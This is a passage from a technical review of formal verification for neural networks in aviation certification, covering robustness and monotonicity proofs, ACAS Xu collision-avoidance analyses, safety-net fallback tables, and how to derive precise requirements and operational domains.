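Monotonicity expresses the idea that a more worn bearing should not get a longer estimate. If higher values of an indicator mean more wear, one can write it as

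if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ aᵢ + ε for each chosen input i, then N(x) ≤ N(a).

The stability and monotonicity formulas both have the form that verification tools accept. Stability supports LM-12. Monotonicity supports LM-10 because it is closer to a requirement on the network's behaviour. It is also more informative than stability, since it specifies which way the output should move.

Even together, these properties do not show that the network's estimates are accurate. A network that output "500 hours" for every bearing would satisfy both at every point. The applicant would find the fault only by comparing the estimates with the true lifetimes in the test data, as LM-09 requires.

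The analysis used abstract interpretation to prove properties and simulation to refute them, since neither method can do both. For the two-neuron network from earlier, interval arithmetic could not refute the false bound |y| ≤ 0.15 or prove the true bound |y| ≤ 0.3. Simulation would soon refute the false bound but find no counterexample to the true one, which would remain unproven until engineers used a more precise method.

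Collins also assessed how well the tools scaled, and EASA concluded that the scalability of formal methods needed further development. Verification takes more computation as the radius ε or the number of inputs that may vary increases, because either change leaves more neurons undecided.

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) offered the problem to developers of verification tools, with public copies of the networks, the test data and the procedure for generating properties. Results on the benchmark give a measure of progress since 2023. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems. The counterexamples it found do not necessarily indicate a poor network, since a good benchmark needs some false properties. An applicant who found counterexamples in a real project would have to retrain the network or justify a looser tolerance.

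Scalability is therefore no longer an obstacle for these problems. But they are narrow, because each stability property varies at most 16 inputs, whereas real sensor noise would affect most of them at once.

### From test points to the whole domain

Kirov and colleagues began with global properties, which apply to all inputs, but replaced them with local properties at the points of the test data set so that existing tools could handle the problem. Such a proof covers only the neighbourhoods of those points, although LM-12 requires coverage of the whole ODD.

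Local robustness proofs can leave most of the ODD uncovered. If each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a proof with a radius of 0.01 around a test point covers a box with sides of 0.02. Proofs around 10,000 test points then cover at most 8% of the ODD with three inputs, and at most 0.003% with five. For the bearing-life network, the share is exactly zero, because fixing most of the inputs leaves each box with no volume.

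Engineers could choose the points so that the boxes fill the ODD without gaps. That would take 50³ = 125,000 proofs for three inputs and about 310 million for five. The result would also be slightly weaker, because two nearby inputs may fall in neighbouring boxes. The local proofs then guarantee only that their outputs differ by at most 4δ, with up to 2δ between the first input and a point on the shared boundary and up to 2δ between that point and the second input. To guarantee δ overall, engineers would have to prove δ/4 in each box. For 400 inputs, there would be far too many boxes to prove.

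Volume may be too harsh a measure. Most points in a 400-dimensional box could never come from a real bearing, because a bearing's indicators change in related ways as it wears. If the realistic inputs occupy a small part of the ODD and the test points represent that part well, the local proofs could cover much of what matters. Kirov and colleagues call their set of local properties representative, but leave the empirical evidence for this and a mathematical bound on the approximation to future work. Until someone supplies these, the argument depends on the quality of the test data, which is one of the hardest things to demonstrate under DM-07.

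Cofer lists some techniques that could narrow the gap. One is to analyse the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each input, and derive an upper limit on the output between data points. A sound limit on the gradient that holds throughout the operational design domain (ODD) proves stability across the ODD without any test points. Another technique, for simple systems, is to round each input to the nearest value in the training data before it reaches the network, so that the network only receives inputs engineers have already checked.

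Local proofs at test points are better evidence for LM-12 than tests at the same points, because each proof covers a region around its point and would catch a fault there that a single test could miss. An applicant could reasonably offer them as the "verification cases" that EASA describes. The authority would then have to decide whether the cases were sufficient, as it would for ordinary tests. To avoid that judgement, the applicant would need a proof over the whole ODD, which so far is realistic only for networks with a few numerical inputs.

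## Proofs over the whole input range of small networks

A proof is most likely to earn certification credit when the network has a few bounded numerical inputs and approximates a known function. Engineers can then divide the whole operational design domain into pieces small enough for a verifier to check, and they know what the output should be in each piece.

### Bounding the error cell by cell

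*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method from Collins Aerospace for such networks. Engineers divide the input space into cells. For each cell, a tool based on abstract interpretation tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point. Where the proof fails, engineers sample or generate more reference data, split the cell and try again. Heuristics guide the splitting so that it needs as little new data as possible. Once every cell passes, the error is proven to stay below the threshold over the whole input range.

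A simple version of the argument bounds the error in each cell by adding three numbers, as in the earlier bound for a locally robust network. Suppose a cruise altitude network has an error of 20 feet at the centre of a cell. Within the cell, the network's output differs from its value at the centre by at most 60 feet, and the reference function's by at most 50 feet. The error anywhere in the cell is then at most 20 + 60 + 50 = 130 feet.

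If the threshold is 100 feet, this cell fails, although the true error may well be smaller than the bound because the three worst cases need not occur together. Halving the sides of the cell roughly halves the last two terms. If the error at the new centres is also 20 feet, the bound drops to about 75 feet and the smaller cells pass. If the network is more than 100 feet wrong at some point, splitting cannot help, and the engineers have to retrain it and verify every cell again.

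Engineers get the 20 feet by running the network and the reference function at one point, and they get the 60 feet from the verifier. The 50 feet is harder to justify because it concerns the reference function, which a neural network verifier does not analyze.

If the reference is a formula, its derivatives give the limit. For example, if the best altitude falls by at most 200 feet per tonne of aircraft weight, and the cell extends a quarter of a tonne either side of its centre, the altitude changes by at most 50 feet from its value at the centre. If the reference is a table with linear interpolation, the largest change within one box of the table occurs at a corner, so engineers need to check only the corners. A long computer program is more difficult. Engineers could apply abstract interpretation to it, but running it on sample inputs would not be enough, since the samples could miss a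 sudden jump. If the 50 feet is only an estimate, so is the 130, and the argument is no longer a formal analysis as DO-333 defines it.

The reference function may jump. If it returns a flight level, its output changes in steps of perhaps 1,000 feet. Some cells will contain a step, and in those cells the last term will be 1,000 feet however small the cells are. One solution is to train the network on the smooth optimum altitude and round the result in conventional code.

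This kind of bound supports LM-04. It also limits instability for LM-12, because the outputs at two nearby inputs can differ by at most 260 feet (2 × 130) more than the reference values do.

Computing time rises steeply with the number of inputs. With 50 cells per input and a tenth of a second per cell, one processor would take about three and a half hours to check the 125,000 cells of a three-input network, and almost a year to check the 312.5 million cells of a five-input one. Many processors can share the work, but a ten-input network would have about 10¹⁷ cells. A reference value must also be computed for each cell, which may take longer than the proofs if developers trained the network because the reference algorithm is slow. Starting with large cells and splitting only those where the proof fails avoids much of this work. So does splitting along one input at a time, which turns a five-input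 cell into two cells instead of 32.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Once a second, it either reports "clear of conflict" or advises the aircraft it protects (the ownship) to turn left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn or 3 for a strong one. Its designers computed the advice in advance with a probabilistic model of encounters and stored a score for each advisory in a large table.

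The table is too big for most aircraft computers. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, it exceeds 2 GB even after its designers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, and an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to use it. One current flight management computer has 512 MB. The neural networks that researchers trained to replace the table need less than 3 MB.

There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

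Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of an early prototype. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* credits them with proving all ten, but their own results were more mixed:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
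| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

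The counterexamples in the 35 networks came from a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder was far away. The researchers decided that this bias was acceptable, which in effect meant that the property was wrong. The last counterexample was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

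The timeouts matter less today because α,β-CROWN solved all 186 collision avoidance problems in the 2026 competition. LM-12 requires proving stability over all inputs at once, which Katz and colleagues could do only for small networks.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single run of a single network. A proof that the network will advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead does not show that the turn will be sharp enough, or that the next advisory won't reverse it. Pagetti (2023) describes the system's intended function as keeping the intruder out of a protected envelope around the ownship. To prove that the system does this, engineers need a closed-loop analysis of the whole encounter.

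In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the regions in which each advisory is safe to issue, then used Reluplex to look for advisories issued outside those regions. They found thousands in networks trained on a notional avoidance policy.

The first closed-loop results were more encouraging. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, one using horizontal manoeuvres and the other vertical, avoid collisions. They found potentially unsafe encounters when they allowed the aircraft to move less predictably. The horizontal system also had a fixed speed for each aircraft.

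Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, removed that restriction by analysing the original prototype over its full range of speeds and angles. Their other assumptions favoured the prototype. The sensors were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such states into cells, 1,267,200 at the coarsest setting. For each cell, they computed exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier under a given advisory, and kept those in which the network would have issued that advisory. They repeated this step until no states remained, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft were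 more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they had found a path from normal flight to a collision.

They rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on all of them and did not need a neural network verifier. The proof therefore applies to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. To find out whether a collision also occurred in the original system, they replayed the encounter without rounding.

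The search usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, the ownship was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and would have missed, but the network turned the ownship back into its path, and the two passed within about 250 feet.

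In a third case, the intruder was slow, and the cause was probably the way the input represents direction. The direction to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps by 360 degrees when the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, even though the intruder has barely moved. At that moment, a few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

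Random simulation would have missed much of what the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. The ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in those collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the altitude difference was changing, the simulations found only one collision in about 20 million encounters.

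Bak and Tran proved safety in 32 minutes for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives the maximum speed in the ACAS standards as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so nearly all of the proved range is above that limit. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet in a second, so they could pass within 500 feet of each other between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

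A correct closed-loop proof can still miss such collisions. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, analysed the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, including the switching between networks, and guaranteed safety in every scenario they proposed. Each scenario covered only a limited set of starting positions, so this result does not contradict Bak and Tran. An authority receiving such a proof would need to ask how much of the ODD the scenarios cover.

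The table might contain the same advice for the same encounters, so the collisions do not show that the networks copied it badly. Matching the table and avoiding collisions are separate requirements, and an applicant needs evidence for both.

### A network with no table behind it

The case is much weaker without a reference function, as with the Boeing avoidance network that Cofer and two colleagues analysed with Marabou. The network's developers trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft. It has eight inputs and 128 hidden neurons, and its output is a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second. It had already flown in a controlled test with two small aircraft.

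The researchers examined the case where the intruder is exactly 2,000 metres away. If the network always keeps the distance from shrinking at that boundary, the aircraft can never cross it. They considered only cases where a turn within the network's limits could prevent a violation. For every direction to the intruder that they tried, they found some where the network did not make that turn. The simulation had probably reached this boundary too rarely for the network to learn what to do there.

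They also checked six typical encounters. The network behaved as expected in only one, where the aircraft flew side by side in the same direction. In a separate robustness check at five points, changing the scaled inputs at one point by just 0.02 switched the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

These findings are useful, and the network had few enough inputs to verify. But each analysis covered only part of the ODD. A sine function relates some of the inputs, and Marabou accepted only linear constraints, so the researchers had to hold one angle fixed. More importantly, nobody could prove a bound on the network's error, because nobody had defined the correct turn for every input. Even if all six encounters had gone well, the applicant would still have had to argue that six were enough.

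### Falling back on the table

For ACAS Xu, engineers can keep the original table for the regions where a proof fails. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed such a hybrid system in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the input space into boxes with neighbouring table entries at the corners. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it matches the table's advisory at one of the corners. The system keeps a "safety net" of table entries for the boxes that fail. In flight, a small conventional program checks which box the aircraft is in and uses either the network or the stored entries.

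Covering all five inputs would have required about 37 billion boxes, so the researchers considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed their speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. A fast, incomplete tool took about 15 minutes to check them, and complete verifiers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The networks took up 122 and 218 MB, and the safety nets only 162 and 39 kB.

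The researchers justified the fixed speeds as the worst case most of the time. That is reasonable for a demonstration but too weak for a proof over the whole ODD. In Bak and Tran's first two collisions, the intruder was about eight to ten times as fast as the ownship.

The rule for passing a box also defines which advisories count as correct between table entries. About 87% of the boxes have the same advisory at every corner, so the correct answer is clear. In the others, the rule accepts any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. This is open to objection, because a network can pass while giving "strong right" next to a corner where the table has "strong left".

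The rule can also reject good advice, because the original system interpolates between the scores in the table. Suppose the scores for left, right and clear are 0, 10 and 4 at one corner, and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. Halfway between them, the interpolated scores are 5, 5 and 4, so clear has the lowest score and the original system reports "clear of conflict". The rule would reject a network that gave the same advisory there, because it is not the advisory at either corner.

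A disagreement with the table is not always a fault. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a simulated encounter in which the network alerted the ownship seven seconds earlier than the table, which avoided a near collision. A safety net would override such improvements. An applicant may accept that loss to keep the argument simple, since the table is part of an industry standard and can therefore serve as the requirement. Damour and colleagues still compared the two systems in simulated encounters, because they thought agreement with the table might not be sufficient evidence.

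Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed the certification argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, using the draft of the standard that became ED-324. They call the argument their free interpretation of the draft, so it does not show what a certification authority would accept.

### Checking every grid point

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, uses a simpler construction that needs no verifier. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. In flight, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point. They applied this to HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical), two open-source systems modelled on ACAS X.

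| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems would fit on current aircraft computers. The VCAS networks are wrong at only about 2% of the points, but the roughly 800,000 corrections take up over 99% of the memory. The researchers estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

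They argue that the check satisfies many of EASA's objectives. The argument is convincing for LM-04, since the combined system makes no errors on the grid, and for LM-10, if the requirement is agreement with the table. It is weaker for stability under LM-12, because the table switches abruptly between advisories and the applicant would still have to decide which switches are acceptable.

IMP-11 calls for tests on the target computer. A check on a workstation does not provide them, but engineers could repeat the check on the target. At 20 microseconds per grid point, the workstation checks all of the roughly 2.2 million points in HCAS in less than a minute. A computer a hundred times slower would need a little more than an hour. The result would be an exhaustive set of ordinary tests, and the applicant would not need DO-333 for them.

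Rounding the inputs makes this possible but also changes the system. On the HCAS grid, the directions are 9 degrees apart and the longest distances are 8,000 feet apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent position by thousands of feet. Bak and Tran used finer steps of 250 feet and 1.5 degrees for their safety proof. Perfect agreement on a coarse grid does not show that the rounded system avoids collisions, so the applicant would still need to analyze that system in closed loop.

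The full ACAS Xu system would be a much larger task. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard allows speeds up to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that a comparable grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, more than 20,000 times as many as HCAS. They caution that their memory figures do not predict the size of a production system.

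## Requirements precise and complete enough to prove

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. A cruise altitude network that recommends 20,000 feet regardless of aircraft weight or weather is useless, but it provably satisfies every local robustness property, for any radius ε and any tolerance δ, including zero, because its output never changes. If the aircraft can always reach 20,000 feet, the recommendation also provably stays below the ceiling.

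An accurate network can fail a requirement that the constant network passes. Suppose the best altitude falls by 200 feet per tonne, and the verifier lets the weight vary by half a tonne either way. A perfect network then changes its recommendation by up to 100 feet, so it fails if δ is 50 feet. According to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), even the most accurate networks fail properties of this kind.

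Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, object that the regions used in robustness proofs are arbitrary and that it is unclear what safety claim such a proof supports. That depends on how ε and δ were chosen. Local robustness is a property of a network, and it becomes a requirement only if someone can derive both values from the system's requirements.

### Deriving the radius and the tolerance

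The radius ε comes from the accuracy of the inputs. Suppose the weight estimate is accurate to within 500 kilograms, and developers scale the permitted range of 40 to 80 tonnes to run from 0 to 1. Then ε is 500/40,000 = 0.0125. An engineer who divided by the maximum weight instead of the range would get half that radius, and the verifier would not detect the mistake.

A stated accuracy often covers most estimates but not all of them. If 95% of estimates fall within 500 kilograms of the true value and the errors follow a normal distribution, the radius must be about 1,560 kilograms to cover all but one in a billion.

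The tolerance comes from whatever uses the output. Suppose the rest of the system can accept a recommendation within 400 feet of the best altitude f, and the network is at most 130 feet wrong when its inputs are exact. For true inputs x and measured inputs x′,

|N(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |N(x′) − N(x)| + |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ + 130,

so δ can be at most 270 feet.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) contains a calculation of this kind for a car's adaptive cruise control. A network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe if the estimate is within 0.14 of the true distance, on the study's scale. The network's own inaccuracy took up 0.073 of this, leaving 0.067 for δ. The researchers proved that the assumed disturbance could change the output by at most 0.0568, so the total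 error stayed within the limit. When they increased the disturbance, the estimate sometimes left the safe range, although they observed no unsafe state.

Both calculations depend on a limit on the network's inaccuracy, which is the hardest number to justify. Engineers can only measure inaccuracy on examples unless they have a reference function, in which case they may not need the robustness proof. For example, if the cruise altitude network is within 130 feet of f everywhere, and f changes by at most 100 feet over the sensor error, the recommendation is within 230 feet of the best altitude whatever δ is. Local robustness is most useful when engineers know f only at the test points, because it extends each measured error to the surrounding region.

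Structures experts at Airbus helped set the limits in a stability property for neural networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) let each load vary by 5% and allowed each stress to change by 5%, or by one unit if the stress was 10 or less. A network trained for two passes through the data failed this property at 442 of 1,000 test points, and another trained for 500 passes failed at 448, so longer training did not make the predictions more stable.

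Some of these failures may be faults in the property. Suppose one load contributes 100 to a stress and a second load subtracts 80, leaving 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the correct stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 45%, so even a network that predicted the stress exactly would fail. Ducoffe and colleagues describe the networks as early prototypes and expect specialists to refine the property.

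Even so, a requirement that may need correction is a better basis for credit than a radius chosen for convenience. If the engineers had reduced the 5% until every point passed, they would have had 1,000 proofs of a property nobody needed. Setting δ to the network's average error would be no better, because a worse network would get a looser tolerance.

### An output for every input

DO-333's substitute for structural coverage requires a set of requirements that specifies the output for every input condition. A reference function f with a tolerance τ does this in one line:

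for every x in the ODD, |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ τ.

A lookup table does the same at its grid points, and also between them once someone has fixed an interpolation rule. Other requirements, such as those for the cruise altitude network, leave much more unspecified.

| Requirement | What it permits at a given input | Constant network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 130 feet of the reference function | A range 260 feet wide | Fails |
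| Below the ceiling | Any altitude up to the ceiling | Passes if its altitude is low enough |
| Stable | Any altitude, if nearby inputs get similar ones | Passes |
| Never higher for a heavier aircraft | Any altitude, if heavier aircraft get no more | Passes |

Engineers could exclude the constant network by requiring an output "within 2,000 feet of the most efficient altitude", but to write that as a formula they would already need a reference function that gives the most efficient altitude. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues more generally that if engineers could formalise correctness, they probably would not need a neural network.

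Some aviation networks have a reference that defines their correct output, because they replace a table that is too large or a calculation that is too slow. That reference may still not be enough for a proof. The Airbus networks replace a structural simulation, which defines the correct stress for any loads. But a space with 216 inputs is too large to divide into cells, and each reference value requires a slow simulation.

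Many networks have no reference. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no onboard sensor measures. They state that they cannot specify the expected output for a given input, so they instead require an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight and an R² above 80%. R² is the share of the variation in the true weights that the estimates explain.

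A constant network fails the R² requirement because its R² is never above zero. But the requirement does not limit the error on any single output. Suppose a network is exactly right on 99 take-offs out of 100 and wrong by 30% of the maximum weight on the other. Its average error is 0.3%. If the true weights have a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum, its R² is 91%, so it passes both requirements.

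### Unintended behaviour

If the requirement is a reference function f, a proof exposes unwanted functions better than structural coverage does, because any departure from f by more than τ, anywhere in the ODD, is a counterexample. Clavière likewise presents a bound on generalisation error as important to ensuring that a model has no unintended behaviour.

If the requirements cover only a few properties, the network can behave in unintended ways wherever those properties don't constrain its output. A network that recommends far too low an altitude for heavy aircraft in cold air would still satisfy the ceiling requirement. A stability proof over the whole ODD would catch a sudden drop but could miss a gradual one. If the tolerance allows a change of 270 feet for every 500 kilograms, the recommendation can drift by 5,400 feet over 10 tonnes.

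DO-333's condition on data flow does not close this gap, because the network reads only the inputs specified in its requirements, and nearly every output depends on all of them.

Paul and colleagues faced this problem with their runway alignment system. Their high-level requirement is that the network "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's. It gives no tolerance, so a verifier could not tell whether an error of half a degree violates it. They also accept that engineers cannot always trace parts of a network to requirements. Their argument relies on listing the ways the network can fail and covering each with a requirement on the network or on the system that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if the estimates from all three cameras disagree for ten cycles in a row.

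This safeguard would miss a mistake that all three networks made together. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of failure conditions is hard to prove complete. Their approach therefore moves the problem of completeness from the requirements to the safety assessment.

### The operational design domain as a precondition

A proof "for every x in the ODD" needs a formula for the ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe the ODD as a range for each parameter together with relations between parameters. For a network with numerical inputs, this gives

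ODD = { x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, and R₁(x), …, Rₖ(x) all hold }.

The ranges alone form a box, which usually contains impossible inputs. The helicopter network reads 14 flight parameters at 25 moments, half a second apart. If altitude can be anything from 0 to 6,000 metres at each moment, the box includes a helicopter that climbs 6,000 metres in half a second. A verifier might report a counterexample that no helicopter could produce. For a helicopter that climbs or descends at no more than 10 metres per second, engineers can add

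|h(t+1) − h(t)| ≤ 5 metres

for each pair of successive altitudes. This is a linear constraint, so many verifiers can use it directly.

Engineers have to enclose a curved relation between straight lines. For example, at constant air density, dynamic pressure rises with the square of airspeed. With both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the relation is x₂ = x₁². Since

x₁ − ¼ ≤ x₁² ≤ x₁

whenever x₁ is between 0 and 1, engineers can prove the property for every x₂ between x₁ − ¼ and x₁. This strip contains all the real inputs but only 22% of the box.

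A precondition that is too narrow leaves some real inputs outside the proof, while one that is too wide wastes effort and may produce false alarms. A conservative translation therefore widens the set of inputs and narrows the set of permitted outputs.

Christensen and colleagues tried deriving the ODD from recorded states of HCAS and VCAS, the open-source collision avoidance systems. They set the boundary to exclude about 10% of valid recorded states. Almost every point inside the boundary belonged to the known ODD, but it enclosed only 59% of the valid check points for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, so a proof restricted to this region would miss much of the domain. They also tested a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses the data. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points in a region they had excluded. Using it as a precondition for a proof would only add work,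 but a monitor based on it would let the network run outside its intended domain.

Engineers have to decide which conditions matter before they write any formula. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) sets out a method for this and applies it to both systems. The method produces a table of attributes with their values and units, whether those values are inside or outside the domain, and, where possible, the sensor that measures each attribute. The HCAS table has 16 attributes, while the MLEAP project listed six for a comparable system. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses seven for HCAS.

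The additional attributes in the 2025 table include the type of aircraft and how fast it can turn. These affect which advice is best, but they are not inputs to the network, so a formula about its inputs cannot contain them. Engineers have to include them in the model of the aircraft's motion or enforce them in some other way.

The table also assumes that GPS error and the pilot's response time are zero. With no sensor error, ε is zero, so there are no perturbed inputs for a stability proof to cover. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for sensor error in HorizontalCAS, computing the possible advisories took about 100 times as long, and they could no longer prove safety. They could not rule out that the network would keep switching between strong left and strong right turns until the aircraft came dangerously close.

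EASA expects subject-matter experts to check that the ODD's parameters are correct and complete. The 2025 method adds a check against applicable standards and further data sets. However, the experts review a table that has no formal syntax, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness, so someone has to translate it by hand into the formula the verifier uses. Under DO-333, another person would have to review that translation.

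A reviewer might find gaps in the helicopter network's stability requirement. Its formula adds the same ε to all 350 inputs, so as written it does not cover one input rising while another falls. Valot and colleagues were concerned with rounding errors and set ε to the smallest step in the computer's number format, so a proof of this requirement would not cover sensor noise.

Tools can prevent some translation errors. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists FRET, a NASA tool that turns requirements in restricted English into formulas. But *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB, the standard input format in the verification competition, cannot express properties that compare several networks or several runs of one. To prove stability over the whole ODD, engineers may have to build a new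 network from two copies of the original, and a reviewer then has to check that construction too.

### Where specifications come from

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues surveyed the properties that researchers had specified for networks, including robustness, monotonicity and relations between inputs and outputs. They found that the input-output relations were typically partial specifications. Engineers can often specify the whole system more precisely than the network. For example, an emergency braking system must keep a moving car more than a set distance from every obstacle.

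Deriving a network requirement from a system requirement is harder. In earlier work, Seshia and colleagues derived regions of the input space in which to search for faults, but these regions were not a specification of the network. The adaptive cruise control study could go further because the network's output was a single distance with a known role in the controller.

Another approach extracts specifications from the trained network. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a chosen output property and look for a pattern of active and inactive neurons that guarantees it. They then drop neurons that the guarantee does not need. In the two-neuron network from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), suppose the chosen property is y ≤ 0. If the first neuron is inactive, y cannot be positive, whatever the second neuron does. This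 gives the contract

if x₁ ≤ x₂, then y ≤ 0.

Such a contract resembles the ones Airbus engineers wrote for their C functions, but it records what the network does rather than what it should do. For the constant network, the contract would be "for every input, recommend 20,000 feet", which is true but unhelpful. These contracts are more useful for finding faults. A specialist who read "above 75 tonnes in cold air, recommend less than 10,000 feet" would notice a problem nobody had thought to test for.

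An applicant using an inferred contract as a requirement would have to justify it like a derived requirement, because it does not come from a higher-level requirement. Gopinath and colleagues also note that proving a contract may not be feasible for a large network. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a later tool for the same purpose, with initial experiments on vision-language models. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) similarly derives activation patterns from a network and its training data, so its specifications can also inherit the network's mistakes.

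A specification from an independent source avoids this circularity. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) introduces SpecTRA, which derives specifications from observations of trusted conventional algorithms by grouping situations in which they behave alike. These specifications revealed previously unknown weaknesses in networks that control video streaming quality and internet congestion. The method could suit aviation, where a conventional algorithm often exists for the same function as the network. However, a specification based on observations only estimates what the algorithm does in situations that were not observed.

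*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network, perhaps supplied by a regulator, as the specification. The second network would also need assurance.

### Whether partial specifications earn partial credit

Supporters of proofs can reply that an incomplete specification still earns some credit. DO-333 lets an applicant formalise a few requirements, verify the rest by other means, and show compliance one requirement at a time. Even for the constant network, a proof that it never exceeds the ceiling deserves credit, and ordinary tests will then reject the network for poor accuracy.

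Proving only some of the requirements is not enough for objectives that concern the requirements as a set. Proving nine requirements out of ten does not rule out 90% of unwanted functions, because a single missing requirement can leave any number of them undetected. The properties that Collins Aerospace (2023) checked on the bearing-life network, for example, do not establish how accurate its estimates are.

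A compromise would be to require completeness only for harmful outputs. Suppose the safety assessment finds that a cruise altitude recommendation can do harm in just two ways, by exceeding the ceiling U or by being so low that the aircraft would use up its fuel reserve. Engineers could calculate the lowest acceptable altitude L for each input and prove

L(x) ≤ N(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the ODD.

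This limits every output without defining the best one. A network that always gives the same output might pass, but it would be inefficient rather than dangerous, and tests could assess its efficiency. The applicant would have to persuade the authority to accept this weaker kind of completeness and to trust that the safety assessment had found every harmful output.

The compromise works only if engineers can calculate the limits without knowing the right answer. For the bearing-life network, the harmful error is overestimating the bearing's remaining life, which is the unknown the network is supposed to estimate. In collision avoidance, whether a turn is harmful depends on where both aircraft go next, so setting the limits requires the kind of closed-loop analysis that found collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype.

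## Camera images and other perception inputs

For a network that reads camera images, engineers struggle to define both the inputs and the correct outputs. Written as a formula, the requirement "detects every runway" would begin "for every image x that shows a runway". Nobody has a formula for which pixel arrays show a runway, and a program that could reliably identify them would itself be a runway detector.

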